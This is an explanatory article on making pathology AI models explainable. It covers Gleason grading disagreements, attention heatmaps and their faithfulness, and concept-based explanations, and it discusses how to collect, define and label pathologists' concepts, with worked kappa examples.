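# Explaining pathology AI with clinicians' concepts and similar cases

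## How pathologists and image models reach a diagnosis

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease by examining tissue and cells. For most cancers, a pathologist makes the diagnosis that guides treatment by studying a thin slice of the tumour under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan these slices into digital images, and researchers have trained artificial intelligence (AI) models to find cancer in the images, grade it or predict how a patient will fare. Regulators have approved a few such products for cancer detection, including Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026).

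Most of these models return a grade or a probability without giving reasons. Pathologists can justify a diagnosis to one another by naming the visual features that led them to it and comparing the case with others they know. Researchers have tried to explain models in the same two ways, using concepts (visual features that pathologists recognise and name) and similar cases that already have a diagnosis.

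### From tissue to diagnosis

Before anyone can examine a tissue sample, laboratory staff preserve it, embed it in wax and cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are almost transparent, so the staff stain them. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the surrounding material pink.

In *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide for computer scientists, Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain that the pathologist next studies the tissue's architecture at low magnification (2× or 4×), looking at how the cells are arranged, where a tumour ends and whether there is necrosis (dead tissue). At 20× or 40×, the pathologist checks details such as misshapen nuclei and dividing cells. If several diagnoses remain possible, further stains can show whether the cells contain a particular protein.

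Pathologists cannot always reach a diagnosis from the slide alone. Ulcerative colitis and a form of colitis that accompanies diverticula (small pouches in the bowel wall) can look the same under the microscope, and only the patient's history distinguishes them. Pathologists also ask colleagues for second opinions and look through textbooks and atlases for lesions that resemble the one they are examining, a search that *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes as time-consuming for trainees. The final report often lists competing diagnoses and uses phrases such as "suggestive of" or "consistent with" to show how sure the pathologist is.

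Competent pathologists sometimes reach different conclusions. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* argues, with examples from breast pathology, that disagreement may be acceptable professional variation rather than error when the criteria set a threshold on a continuous range of appearances. Prostate cancer also has a well-studied grey zone.

### Gleason grading and its disputed border

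Pathologists grade prostate cancer by its growth pattern, using a system that Dr. Gleason developed while grading tumours for a series of treatment trials in the 1960s. He found that the way a tumour grows predicts its outcome better than the appearance of individual cells or the number of dividing cells, according to *Current grading of prostate cancer*. The system rests on glands, which in the healthy prostate are rings of cells around an opening called the lumen. As the cancer becomes more aggressive, it loses the ability to form them. Pathologists now use three patterns on needle biopsies:

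- Pattern 3: separate, well-formed glands of various sizes.
- Pattern 4: glands that are poorly formed, fused together, cribriform (a sheet of tumour cells with several openings, like a sieve) or glomeruloid (resembling the filtering tufts of the kidney).
- Pattern 5: solid fields, cords or single cells with no glands, or comedonecrosis, in which dead tissue fills the centre of a tumour nest.

A tumour often contains several patterns, so the pathologist adds the numbers of two of them. In the basic scheme, these are the most common and the second most common. A score of 3 + 4 = 7 means mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4, and 4 + 3 = 7 means the reverse.

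Treatment can depend on the distinction between patterns 3 and 4. *Three-dimensional analysis reveals two major architectural subgroups of prostate cancer growth patterns* explains that men with a score of 6 are often eligible for surveillance, whereas doctors usually offer active treatment from a score of 7 upwards. Tumours with the same Gleason score can also have different prognoses, depending on their specific features. According to *Comedonecrosis Gleason pattern 5 is associated with worse clinical outcome*, men whose tumours show cribriform growth fare worse, and a 2019 consensus meeting of the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) recommended that reports state whether this growth is present.

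Yet specialists often disagree about where pattern 3 ends. Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, analysed the votes of 23 leading experts on photographs of 87 biopsies from an ISUP reference database. For 36 of the 87, no grade won two-thirds of the votes. The most common cause, in 13 biopsies, was where the slice cut through the glands. A slice through the middle of a healthy-looking gland shows a clear ring, but one that grazes its edge may show only a small clump of cells, which can look like a poorly formed gland. Two neighbouring glands can also look fused. On one such biopsy, the vote split 54% to 46% between 3 + 3 and 3 + 4.

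The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so disagreement in routine work is probably lower. But where experts disagree, developers have no settled answer to train a model on. Egevad and colleagues also ran their own AI system on the biopsies, and it graded eight of the 13 cases with this problem as 3 + 4. Without a reason, such a grade only adds one more opinion. A pathologist who favours 3 + 3 needs to know whether the system responded to glands that are truly fused, glands that were cut at an angle, or something else.

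### How an image model handles a slide

A whole-slide image can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side, far too large for most models to process in one piece, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. A neural network called the patch encoder converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 in one typical set-up) that represents its content. Patches that the encoder treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Developers now usually take the encoder from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on many pathology images.

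The next step is to combine thousands of embeddings into one prediction. Learning to do this is hard because hospital records usually give a diagnosis for the slide, not for each patch. Hegde and colleagues point out that a tumour 100 pixels across would fill only a millionth of a typical slide. If developers labelled every patch on that slide "cancer", nearly all the labels would be wrong. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) avoids this by treating the slide as a bag of patches with a single label.

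Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, set out the mathematics of a common version, attention-based MIL. A small network gives each patch embedding hᵢ a raw score zᵢ. The model converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model then computes a weighted average of the patch embeddings, h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, as the embedding of the whole slide. A final layer turns h into a prediction, such as a grade. During training, the only feedback is whether this prediction matches the slide's label, with no labels showing which patches should count.

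Vision-language models learn from pairs of images and descriptions to place a patch and a phrase that describes it near each other in a shared embedding space. A user can then type "necrosis" and find the closest patches without labelling any first. Li and Su, for example, compared patches with phrases such as "gland formation" and "necrotic tumor cells" and turned each comparison into a score between 0 and 1. A match between a patch and a phrase describes the image, but it does not establish that a separate grading model used that feature. Innani and colleagues also warn that a model's version of a term can drift away from its clinical meaning.

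### What a heatmap shows

The usual way to explain a slide-level prediction is a heatmap, which colours each patch by its score. A pathologist can see at a glance whether the high scores fall on the tumour or on a pen mark, a tissue fold or the edge of the slide. Many heatmaps display the attention weights αᵢ because the model has already computed them.

Those weights have a basic flaw as explanations, because they don't show whether a patch raised or lowered the output. If the final layer is linear and multiplies the slide embedding by coefficients w, patch i contributes αᵢ(w·hᵢ) to the output, and w·hᵢ can be negative. A patch with a weight of 0.2 and a w·hᵢ of −3 lowers the output by 0.6, but on the heatmap it appears as bright as a patch with the same weight that raises the output by 0.6.

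In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of heatmaps, meaning how well they reflect what a model's output depends on. They ranked each slide's patches by heatmap score, removed them 1% at a time and recorded the model's output after each step. If a heatmap is faithful, removing the highest-scoring patches first should change the output quickly, and removing the lowest-scoring ones first should change it slowly. The gap between the two output curves measures faithfulness.

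Across 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and model, attention heatmaps almost always did substantially worse than the three best methods, and often no better than a random ranking. They came closer to the best methods in classification tasks. One of the three simply runs the model on each patch alone and uses the result as that patch's score. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output backwards through the network and can separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

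Li and Su found a related weakness with a different test. When they kept only the patches with the highest attention, macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.078 on average. When they removed those same patches, it changed by only 0.033. The model may well have used the removed patches even though removing them had little effect, because slides often contain redundant evidence. In one set of breast slides, about 73% had at least two separate groups of patches that could each preserve the model's prediction.

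Better methods can fix a misleading heatmap, but it will still show only what Innani and colleagues call "where" and "how much", not "why". A single prostate patch may contain fused glands, enlarged nuclei, inflammation and an unusual shade of pink, and a bright colour over the patch does not show which of them the model responded to. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) observes that heatmaps also do not show how a model combines evidence from different regions. This is a serious gap for Gleason grading, since the difference between 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 depends on the balance of patterns across the tissue.

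### One image, three explanations

In another of the 13 difficult biopsies in the study by Egevad and colleagues, some glands appeared fused, though the angle of the cut might have created that impression. About 58% of the votes went to 3 + 4 and 38% to 3 + 3, and the AI system chose 3 + 4. The study did not produce explanations for that choice, but we can imagine what three different tools might offer.

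A heatmap would highlight the cluster of crowded glands, which the pathologist had probably already noticed. Experts on both sides could accept the highlight without changing their minds.

In a concept explanation, the pathologist would read that the model found fused glands but no cribriform growth, and raised the grade because of the fusion. This gives the pathologist a specific claim to check, perhaps by examining the next slice from the same tissue block. Researchers can produce these explanations by testing a finished model for a concept or by building a model that predicts concepts first.

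An explanation by similar cases might show five archived biopsies that resemble the new one, along with their diagnoses. If four were 3 + 4 with clearly fused glands and one was 3 + 3 with glands cut at an angle, the pathologist could judge which the new case matched better. But the pathologist would have to work out what the images have in common. Hegde and colleagues note that two images can be similar in organ, stain or tissue features, and a search tool has no information about which kind of similarity the user wants.

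### Faithfulness and plausibility

All three explanations could be plausible, in that they make sense to an expert, but unfaithful, in that they are wrong about the model. Innani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "causability" (whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding) and "causal validity" (whether the highlighted feature influences the prediction).

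An explanation can make sense to a pathologist without accurately showing what the model relies on, or the reverse. A heatmap that highlights cribriform glands in a high-grade tumour would make sense to any pathologist, but it is misleading if the prediction stays the same when those glands are hidden. Another heatmap might correctly show that a model depends on the colour cast of a particular scanner. No pathologist would accept that as a reason for a diagnosis, but the heatmap is still useful because it exposes a defect in the model.

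The first case is more dangerous in practice because users have no reason to suspect it. Pathologists cannot detect it by judging whether an explanation seems reasonable. Developers have to alter the image or the model and see whether the output changes. These tests cannot show that a feature makes medical sense, so experts are still needed to judge that.

Innani and colleagues define five further terms, which researchers often use loosely. Interpretability means that a pathologist can follow the model's reasoning directly, as when a grade comes from a count of dividing cells and a measure of gland density. Explainability means that evidence, such as a heatmap, accompanies the output. Transparency means that the developer discloses information about the system, including its training data and known failures. Justifiability means that a hospital can defend its use of the tool, and contestability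 means that pathologists and patients can challenge or override the result.

The review also sorts explanation methods into five families:

| Family | How it explains a prediction | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation-based | Traces the output back through the network to regions of the image | Layer-wise relevance propagation; the review also places attention here |
| Perturbation-based | Hides or alters parts of the image and measures the effect on the output | Occlusion |
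| Feature-based | Divides the prediction among measured features, or displays the network's internal responses | SHAP, applied to cell or gland counts |
| Concept-based | Relates the prediction to features that pathologists name | Concept activation vectors, concept bottleneck models, vision-language models |
| Example-based | Presents real or altered cases for comparison | Prototypes, counterfactual images |

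Explanations within these families also differ in three ways. An explanation may be part of the model's own computation or come from a separate procedure applied after training. It may require access to the model's internal workings or only to its inputs and outputs. It may cover a single case or the model's behaviour across many patients.

Most pathology research has used explanations to produce visualisations such as heatmaps. Innani and colleagues find that concept-based methods "remain underutilized", though they consider these methods more useful in clinical work than pixel-level heatmaps. They attribute this to the need for labels recording which concepts appear in which images, since experts' time is expensive and experts disagree. For example, pathologists must decide which glands are fused before a model can learn to recognise fused glands, and the panel disagreed about this in the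 13 biopsies on the border of pattern 4.

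## Collecting the concepts pathologists use

Before pathologists label images, the development team has to choose a list of concepts for them to use. A model trained on those labels can be explained only in terms of the concepts on the list. If the list includes fused glands but not glands cut at an angle, the explanations cannot include the possibility that divided the experts on those borderline prostate biopsies.

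### Guidelines and interviews

Grading guidelines and textbooks are the easiest place to start, because experts have already named the features and linked them to grades. The Gleason system supplies terms such as cribriform glands and comedonecrosis, and 54 pathologists have since annotated images with a vocabulary based on it. A language model can also extract candidate terms from the literature.

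Written criteria are usually clearest about typical examples, which are the easiest to judge. A trainee can't tell from "poorly formed" how poorly formed a gland has to be. People who write grading criteria also have little reason to mention features that don't affect the grade but could mislead a model, such as a fold in the tissue or a blurred area.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An interviewer can ask which textbook criteria fail in practice, what informal terms a department uses and which conditions its trainees confuse. Researchers can also hear the terms in use during design sessions, such as those Google held with pathologists for its image-search tool SMILY.

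Experts' time is the main resource needed to collect these concepts. King, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, interviewed 20 pathologists and 5 trainees in the north of England about the use of AI in their field. The interviews lasted 56 minutes on average. At that length, 25 interviews about visual features would produce about 23 hours of recordings to transcribe and analyse. Pathologists interviewed away from the microscope may also just repeat what textbooks say.

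### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Much of a pathologist's skill is perceptual. It comes from seeing thousands of cases and works quickly, often before any words come to mind. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge "tacit" because people can use it without being able to state it fully. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis, and getting specialists to state those rules became a notorious bottleneck.

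Several of King and colleagues' interviewees said that pathologists, too, work as a black box. One said that experienced colleagues "can look at a slide and say it has that sort of picture", whereas junior pathologists go through the layers and cell types systematically. Another said, "We work in a complete black box", and contrasted pathology with radiology, where other doctors like to look at the x-rays themselves. Interviewees also pointed out that a pathologist may not know which features a colleague used to reach a decision.

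These remarks describe two problems. A pathologist whom nobody questions may still be able to give good reasons when asked, but one who recognises the "picture" at a glance may not, and may offer a textbook reason that played no part in the decision. The researchers had asked about the black-box nature of AI and did not test how well anyone could explain a diagnosis, so the interviews cannot show how common either problem is. The interviews do suggest that a team should recruit trainees and teachers as well as senior specialists, because trainees and teachers still have to describe what they see.

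### Thinking aloud and comparing images

Pathologists can also say what they are looking at while they diagnose real cases. If the software records where they move on the slide and how far they zoom in, the team can match each comment to a region and a magnification. The team will also hear about possibilities the pathologist considered and rejected.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set out the theory behind this method in the 1980s, distinguished between voicing one's thoughts and explaining them, because asking people for reasons can change how they do a task. An interviewer should therefore say little more than "keep talking" and save any questions until the case is finished. The recordings still take a long time to analyse, and pathologists say less when they recognise a case quickly, so an easy one may produce nothing more than "that's cancer".

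Comparing images can get around this because pathologists judge the images before putting their reasons into words. In a technique that the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, an interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. A pathologist might set one prostate image apart immediately and only then notice that the other two have a strand of stroma (supporting tissue) between the glands. With two images, the interviewer can ask what would have to change in one for it to get the other's diagnosis.

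Contrast also helps with subtle features. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) examined two patterns that a model used to predict a mutation in lung cancer. Example images of both showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the opening of a gland. The team then generated series of images in which one pattern grew stronger while the others stayed fixed. These series revealed a difference that the example images alone had not made clear. One pattern included the stroma around the glands, while the other mainly concerned the tumour cells lining them.

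The number of possible comparisons grows quickly, however. Ten images can form 120 sets of three, and twenty can form 1,140, so the team has to select sets that lie close to a boundary it cares about. Pathologists are also unlikely to mention a feature that all the images share, and they may pick out an image for an irrelevant reason, such as a darker stain.

### Agreeing on the terms

By this point a team will have several people's terms for overlapping concepts. A panel of experts can merge synonyms, drop terms that only one person uses and settle definitions. In the Delphi method, a common format, experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This limits the influence of the most senior expert, but it takes time to organise, and the panel can reject a useful distinction that only a few people make.

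Pathologists who use the same terms can also still disagree about what they see. The experts who voted on the difficult prostate biopsies all knew the same grading system, yet they often disagreed about the grade. A panel may accept a phrase such as "poorly formed glands" because each member interprets it differently. The panel should therefore agree on example images as well as wording, including some borderline ones.

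### When a model finds the pattern first

All of these methods start from what pathologists already notice, but a model may rely on a pattern for which they have no name. A team can then have software group similar images and ask pathologists what each group has in common. In an early attempt, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, grouped cells in breast tissue and interpreted two of the groups themselves, one as cells that were probably dividing. They left it as a next step to have experts name the groups.

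Researchers have taken this route furthest in colorectal cancer. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a model, developed using 3,652 cases, that predicts survival from slides. Familiar clinical and pathological facts, such as the tumour's grade and its spread to lymph nodes, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores. The team then used a separate image-similarity model to sort patches of the slides into 200 groups. Together, the amounts of these groups in each case accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation, and ten of the groups alone accounted for 57% to 61%.

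Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from those ten groups. Most of their descriptions combined several established terms, and one group contained out-of-focus regions. The group with the strongest link to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat, a pattern the team called the tumour adipose feature (TAF). In a test with 200 patches, two pathologists recognised TAF with 87.0% and 90.5% accuracy. Three non-pathologists scored between 90.0% and 95.5%, so recognising TAF in a patch does not seem to take years of training.

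Scoring a whole case is harder, because a pathologist has to search every slide and judge how much of the feature is present. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested this with two pathologists who had 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology. The two discussed example patches and used a set of archived cases to align their scoring. They then independently examined the glass slides of 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and scored TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal or widespread.

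The pathologists chose the same category in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa (κ) of 0.69. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each pathologist used each label the same number of times but assigned the labels at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since most patients did not have widespread TAF, the pathologists would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance, which is why 90% agreement gives a κ of only 0.69. For comparison, L'Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of 0.23 to 0.28 for lymphovascular invasion (tumour cells inside small vessels) on routine stains, a feature that pathologists have assessed for years.

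After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with widespread TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it. Overall survival was not detectably worse for patients with unifocal or multifocal TAF. The distinction the pathologists made most reliably was therefore also the one most strongly linked to survival. But only two pathologists took part, they had trained together, and all the patients came from one hospital, so agreement could be lower between pathologists who trained separately.

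Naming the pattern also did not settle what counted as an example of it. Another group had independently described SARIFA (stroma areactive invasion front areas), in which tumour cells at the advancing edge of a cancer touch fat directly, with no scar-like or inflamed tissue in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked published TAF patches against this definition. All 25 patches closest to the centre of the machine-made group met it, but only 66.9% of the full set of 175 did. In the rest, stroma or inflammation often separated the tumour from the fat. Some contained mucus touching the fat but no living tumour cells, and some contained inflammatory cells or small clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer.

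A team that looked only at the most typical patches would have missed all of these variations and defined the group too narrowly. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which found a similar pattern of fat and inflammation, cautions that a machine-made group can mix several visual features. In that case, there may be no precise definition that fits every patch.

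The medical evidence on direct contact between tumour and fat has grown since. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients and reports that this contact was more common in cancers that a deep learning model had rated high-risk. However, every study in a recent meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, was retrospective.

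### Naming the features inside foundation models

Researchers now look for nameable patterns in the foundation models that supply patch embeddings. Each number in an embedding usually reflects a mixture of visual features, so examining the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an embedding x as the sum of a few components from a long list:

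x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction in the embedding space, and each a is the strength of that feature in the patch. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Pathologists can look at the patches where a feature is strongest and decide what, if anything, those patches have in common.

Kim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer and found about 10,000 regularly occurring features. With only 30 features active per patch, the autoencoder accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the original embeddings. Pathologists working with the team confirmed that the features matched recognisable tissue patterns, such as dense sheets of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell).

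*Histoscope* (2026) introduces an open-source tool for inspecting such features and reports a blinded check in which two pathologists judged that 82% of the panels of colorectal images each showed a single concept. The tool had predicted whether each feature was a single concept from how closely it tracked one diagnostic class. The pathologists confirmed all 50 features that the tool had labelled as single concepts, but they also saw a single concept in 32 of the 38 that it had labelled as mixed. Most of those features had captured something that occurs in several diagnostic classes, such as necrosis. Developers should therefore not discard a feature just because it doesn't point to one diagnosis. The 82% measures only whether the images in a panel seemed to belong together, and two pathologists could agree on that but still name the concept differently.

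*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) used outlines that pathologists had already drawn on prostate tissue instead of holding naming sessions. For each Gleason feature, training selected a small set of sparse features that together predicted the share of three pathologists who had marked each spot. This named 69 of the 2,048 sparse features. The method needs no further expert time once the outlines exist, but it can only find concepts already on the annotators' list.

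### From a remark to a defined concept

A term needs a definition before pathologists can use it to label images, wherever the term came from. For example, a pathologist looking at the earlier biopsy, where crowded glands might only have looked fused because of the angle of the cut, might remark, "These are running together, unless I'm just catching the edge."

"Running together" could mean that the glands touch, that they share a wall or that they have merged into a sheet. To find out, an interviewer could bring up an image of crowded but separate glands and ask what is different. If the pathologist replies that those glands still have "a bit of pink between them", the missing strand of stroma becomes the core of the definition. The second half of the remark supplies the look-alike. A first draft might read:

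| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Name | Fused glands |
| Definition | Two or more neighbouring tumour glands that join, with no stroma between them where they meet |
| Include | Joined glands whose separate outlines are still partly recognisable |
| Exclude | Crowded glands with a visible strand of stroma between them; a sheet of tumour cells with several openings, which belongs under "cribriform" |
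| Magnification | Find the group at 4× or 10×, then check the place where the glands meet at 20× |
| Look-alike | Separate glands that the slice cut at an angle; check the neighbouring slices and record "uncertain" if they do not settle it |

A panel would still have to test this, since some specialists may distinguish fused from cribriform glands differently. SARIFA is a real example of how much such rules matter. In colorectal and gastric cancer, its definition requires at least five tumour cells in contact with fat. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that this number keeps the feature distinct from tumour budding, which covers single cells and clusters of up to four.

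Yet Reitsam and colleagues give the threshold as "more than five" cells in one passage and "at least 5" in another, so a cluster of exactly five meets one threshold but not the other. Their reviewers agreed well overall (κ = 0.87). They disagreed most often about whether the tumour touched the fat or a thin rim of stroma lay in between. Pathologists who label fused glands with the draft above would face almost the same question.

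### Testing the list

A team can test its list of concepts on a small set of cases before it pays for thousands of labels. To measure the list's coverage, for example, the team can set some cases aside, collect pathologists' reasons for each diagnosis and count the reasons that have no matching entry.

Rare concepts are also a problem, because a model needs enough examples to learn from. In the prostate data that Zafeiriou and colleagues used, at least two of the three pathologists marked each of three features (compressed or angular glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells) at no more than 1,362 spots, compared with at least 3,956 for each of the other six. The researchers judged these three too rare to model reliably and left them out of their concept maps, even though glomeruloid glands and single cells both count towards a Gleason grade.

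A longer list of concepts is not always better, though. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, explained slide-level models with a broad bank of tissue concepts and compared the explanations with pathologists' curated descriptions for seven tasks. When the method spread credit across many concepts, its explanations were no better than a random baseline. When it had to select a few, its explanations recovered a substantial part of the known features.

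Pathologists and the model must also both be able to tell the entries apart. Zafeiriou and colleagues assigned 15 sparse features to cords of tumour cells, 12 to solid groups and 5 to comedonecrosis. These 32 assignments include only 20 different features, because the growth patterns often occur together in the pathologists' outlines. A map of comedonecrosis built from its features could therefore highlight cords with no dead tissue. Conversely, Kim and colleagues' chart of concepts across cancers gives the name "glandular tumor" to two different features. These may be near-duplicates, or the name may be too coarse. A pathologist could find out by comparing images from each.

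Whether a concept is visible depends on the size of the patch. On a typical scan at 20×, each pixel covers 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so a patch 256 pixels wide covers 128 micrometres. At 5×, it covers 512. Wulczyn and colleagues used the wider view, which can show both a tumour cluster and the fat beside it. The narrower view would show more detail in the nuclei but might cut a pair of fused glands in half. Neither view would help with a look-alike that pathologists can rule out only by checking the next slice. If the model will see only one slice, the list should mark such concepts so that nobody expects a firm answer on them.

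To test whether pathologists agree on what the concepts mean, the team can give the definitions to pathologists who did not help write them and have each sort the same images independently. Agreement will depend on how fine the distinctions are. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists classified images generated from the internal activity of a foundation model. Their agreement was high for broad groups of cancers (κ = 0.82) but close to chance for subclasses (κ = 0.11).

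Generated images are harder to read than real ones. When the pathologists sorted colorectal tissue into nine types, κ was 0.75 for real patches and 0.31 for images generated to represent each type. But the classes that overlapped inside the model also tended to be the ones the pathologists disagreed on in real tissue. Clearer wording helps when a definition is vague, but not when two classes look the same in a patch, as cancers of the colon and rectum often do. The team would do better to merge such classes.

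## Labelling images with concepts when pathologists disagree

Pathologists have to label images using a definition, such as the draft entry for fused glands, before a model can learn the concept. Even with a good definition, they will sometimes disagree, so the development team has to plan what each pathologist records and how to turn their records into training data.

### Tags, outlines and measurements

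The simplest concept label is a tag for a whole image, such as "fused glands: present". Tags are quick to make, and some methods need only a small set of tagged patches for each concept. On a larger image, though, a tag does not show which glands the pathologist meant. Pathologists can outline the glands to show this, but outlining takes far longer. Other concepts are amounts, such as the number of dividing cells or the density of lymphocytes, which pathologists have to count or estimate.

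Wahab, Miligy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic annotation for computational pathology*, recommend labelling in phases, first whole slides, then regions or cells. A team also has to specify how exhaustive the outlines should be. If a pathologist marks every fused gland inside a box, the rest of the box can supply examples without fusion. But if the pathologist marks only a few clear ones, the unmarked tissue may contain more, and a model trained to treat that tissue as free of fusion could learn from wrong labels.

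Developers can avoid some of this work by using labels that hospitals already have. *Weakly Supervised Instance-Level Gleason Pattern Estimation Using Primary and Secondary Labels* (2026) describes how to estimate the Gleason pattern of each patch from the two pattern numbers recorded for the slide. Concepts are harder to recover this way because a recorded pattern 4 does not show whether the pathologist saw fused, cribriform or poorly formed glands.

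### Instructions, pilots and panel size

For a competition on detecting dividing cells in breast cancer, two pathologists independently marked the same regions using their usual criteria. One marked 1,088 cells and the other 1,599, according to *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014). A few patients accounted for much of the gap. The organisers had given the pathologists no shared definition of a dividing cell, so nobody could say which count was wrong.

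Wahab and colleagues advise every project to keep a "data dictionary", a document that defines each label, illustrates it with typical images and tells annotators what to mark and in what order. Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*, suggest adding common pitfalls and training materials. But longer instructions do not necessarily help. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) reports an experiment outside pathology in which crowdworkers given longer descriptions with counterexamples made about as many severe errors as those given brief ones.

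A team can test its instructions by running a pilot. Elfer and colleagues ran one for a project, led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, in which pathologists estimate the density of lymphocytes in breast tumours. The pilot was mainly meant to measure how much pathologists vary, so that the team could decide how large the full study needed to be. *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* reports that 29 pathologists made 7,373 annotations on 640 regions, but the first batch of 80 regions received 16 sets of annotations and the other batches only seven to nine. Elfer and colleagues therefore recommend fixing each person's workload before a study starts.

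Cost mostly determines how many pathologists label each image, and many projects settle on two or three. A panel of three is weak evidence of what most pathologists would say. Suppose two-thirds of all pathologists would call a region cribriform and one-third would call it fused. Among three pathologists picked at random, the majority will say "fused" 26% of the time. With nine pathologists, this will still happen 14% of the time. Unanimity can mislead too. If the profession is evenly split, three pathologists picked at random will all agree a quarter of the time.

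### Fleiss' kappa

The kappa introduced earlier compares two pathologists. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. In this invented example, three pathologists judge whether each of six images contains cribriform glands:

| Image | Votes for "present" | Votes for "absent" | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
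| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

In total, 14 of the 18 pairs agree, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.778. To find the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, we square each answer's share of all the votes and add the results. Here each answer received 9 of the 18 votes, so pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The formula is the same as for two pathologists:

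κ = (0.778 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56

Now suppose the concept is rare. All three pathologists answer "absent" for four images, and only one answers "present" for each of the other two. Again 14 of 18 pairs agree, but "absent" now has 16 of the 18 votes, so pₑ rises to 0.802 and κ falls to −0.125. The low value is informative because no two pathologists agreed that the concept was present in any image. However, one more vote for "present" on either of those two images would change κ a lot.

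Radiologists reading chest X-rays also agree more often that a finding is absent than that it is present. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists unanimously ruled out atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) in 200 of 500 test images but unanimously found it in only 32.

### Nine concepts on 1,015 tissue cores

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test so far of labelling by concept in prostate cancer. The team started from a published description of the Gleason patterns, which an experienced urological pathologist helped them shorten and split into separate items. Nine specialists then reviewed the list and asked for wording that matched current international guidelines. For example, the team replaced "hypernephroid pattern", a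 term that experts now discourage, with a description of poorly formed openings and clear cells lying side by side.

The resulting tree has three levels. The bottom level contains 32 detailed descriptions, such as "slit-like lumina". These belong to nine broader concepts, and each concept belongs to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5.

The images showed tissue microarray cores, small discs of tissue that are easier to annotate thoroughly than whole slides. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries took part. One drafted the terminology, six outlined Gleason patterns and 47 applied the descriptions. They had a median of 15 years' experience, and the team grouped the least experienced with senior colleagues.

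In the first of two labelling stages, the team needed an outline of each Gleason pattern on every core. Two of the three image collections already had some pattern labels, and pathologists drew outlines for the third. Where several people had outlined a core, an algorithm called STAPLE merged their outlines by estimating how reliable each person was. In 19 images, the merged outline made no biological sense, so the team used the closest individual outline instead.

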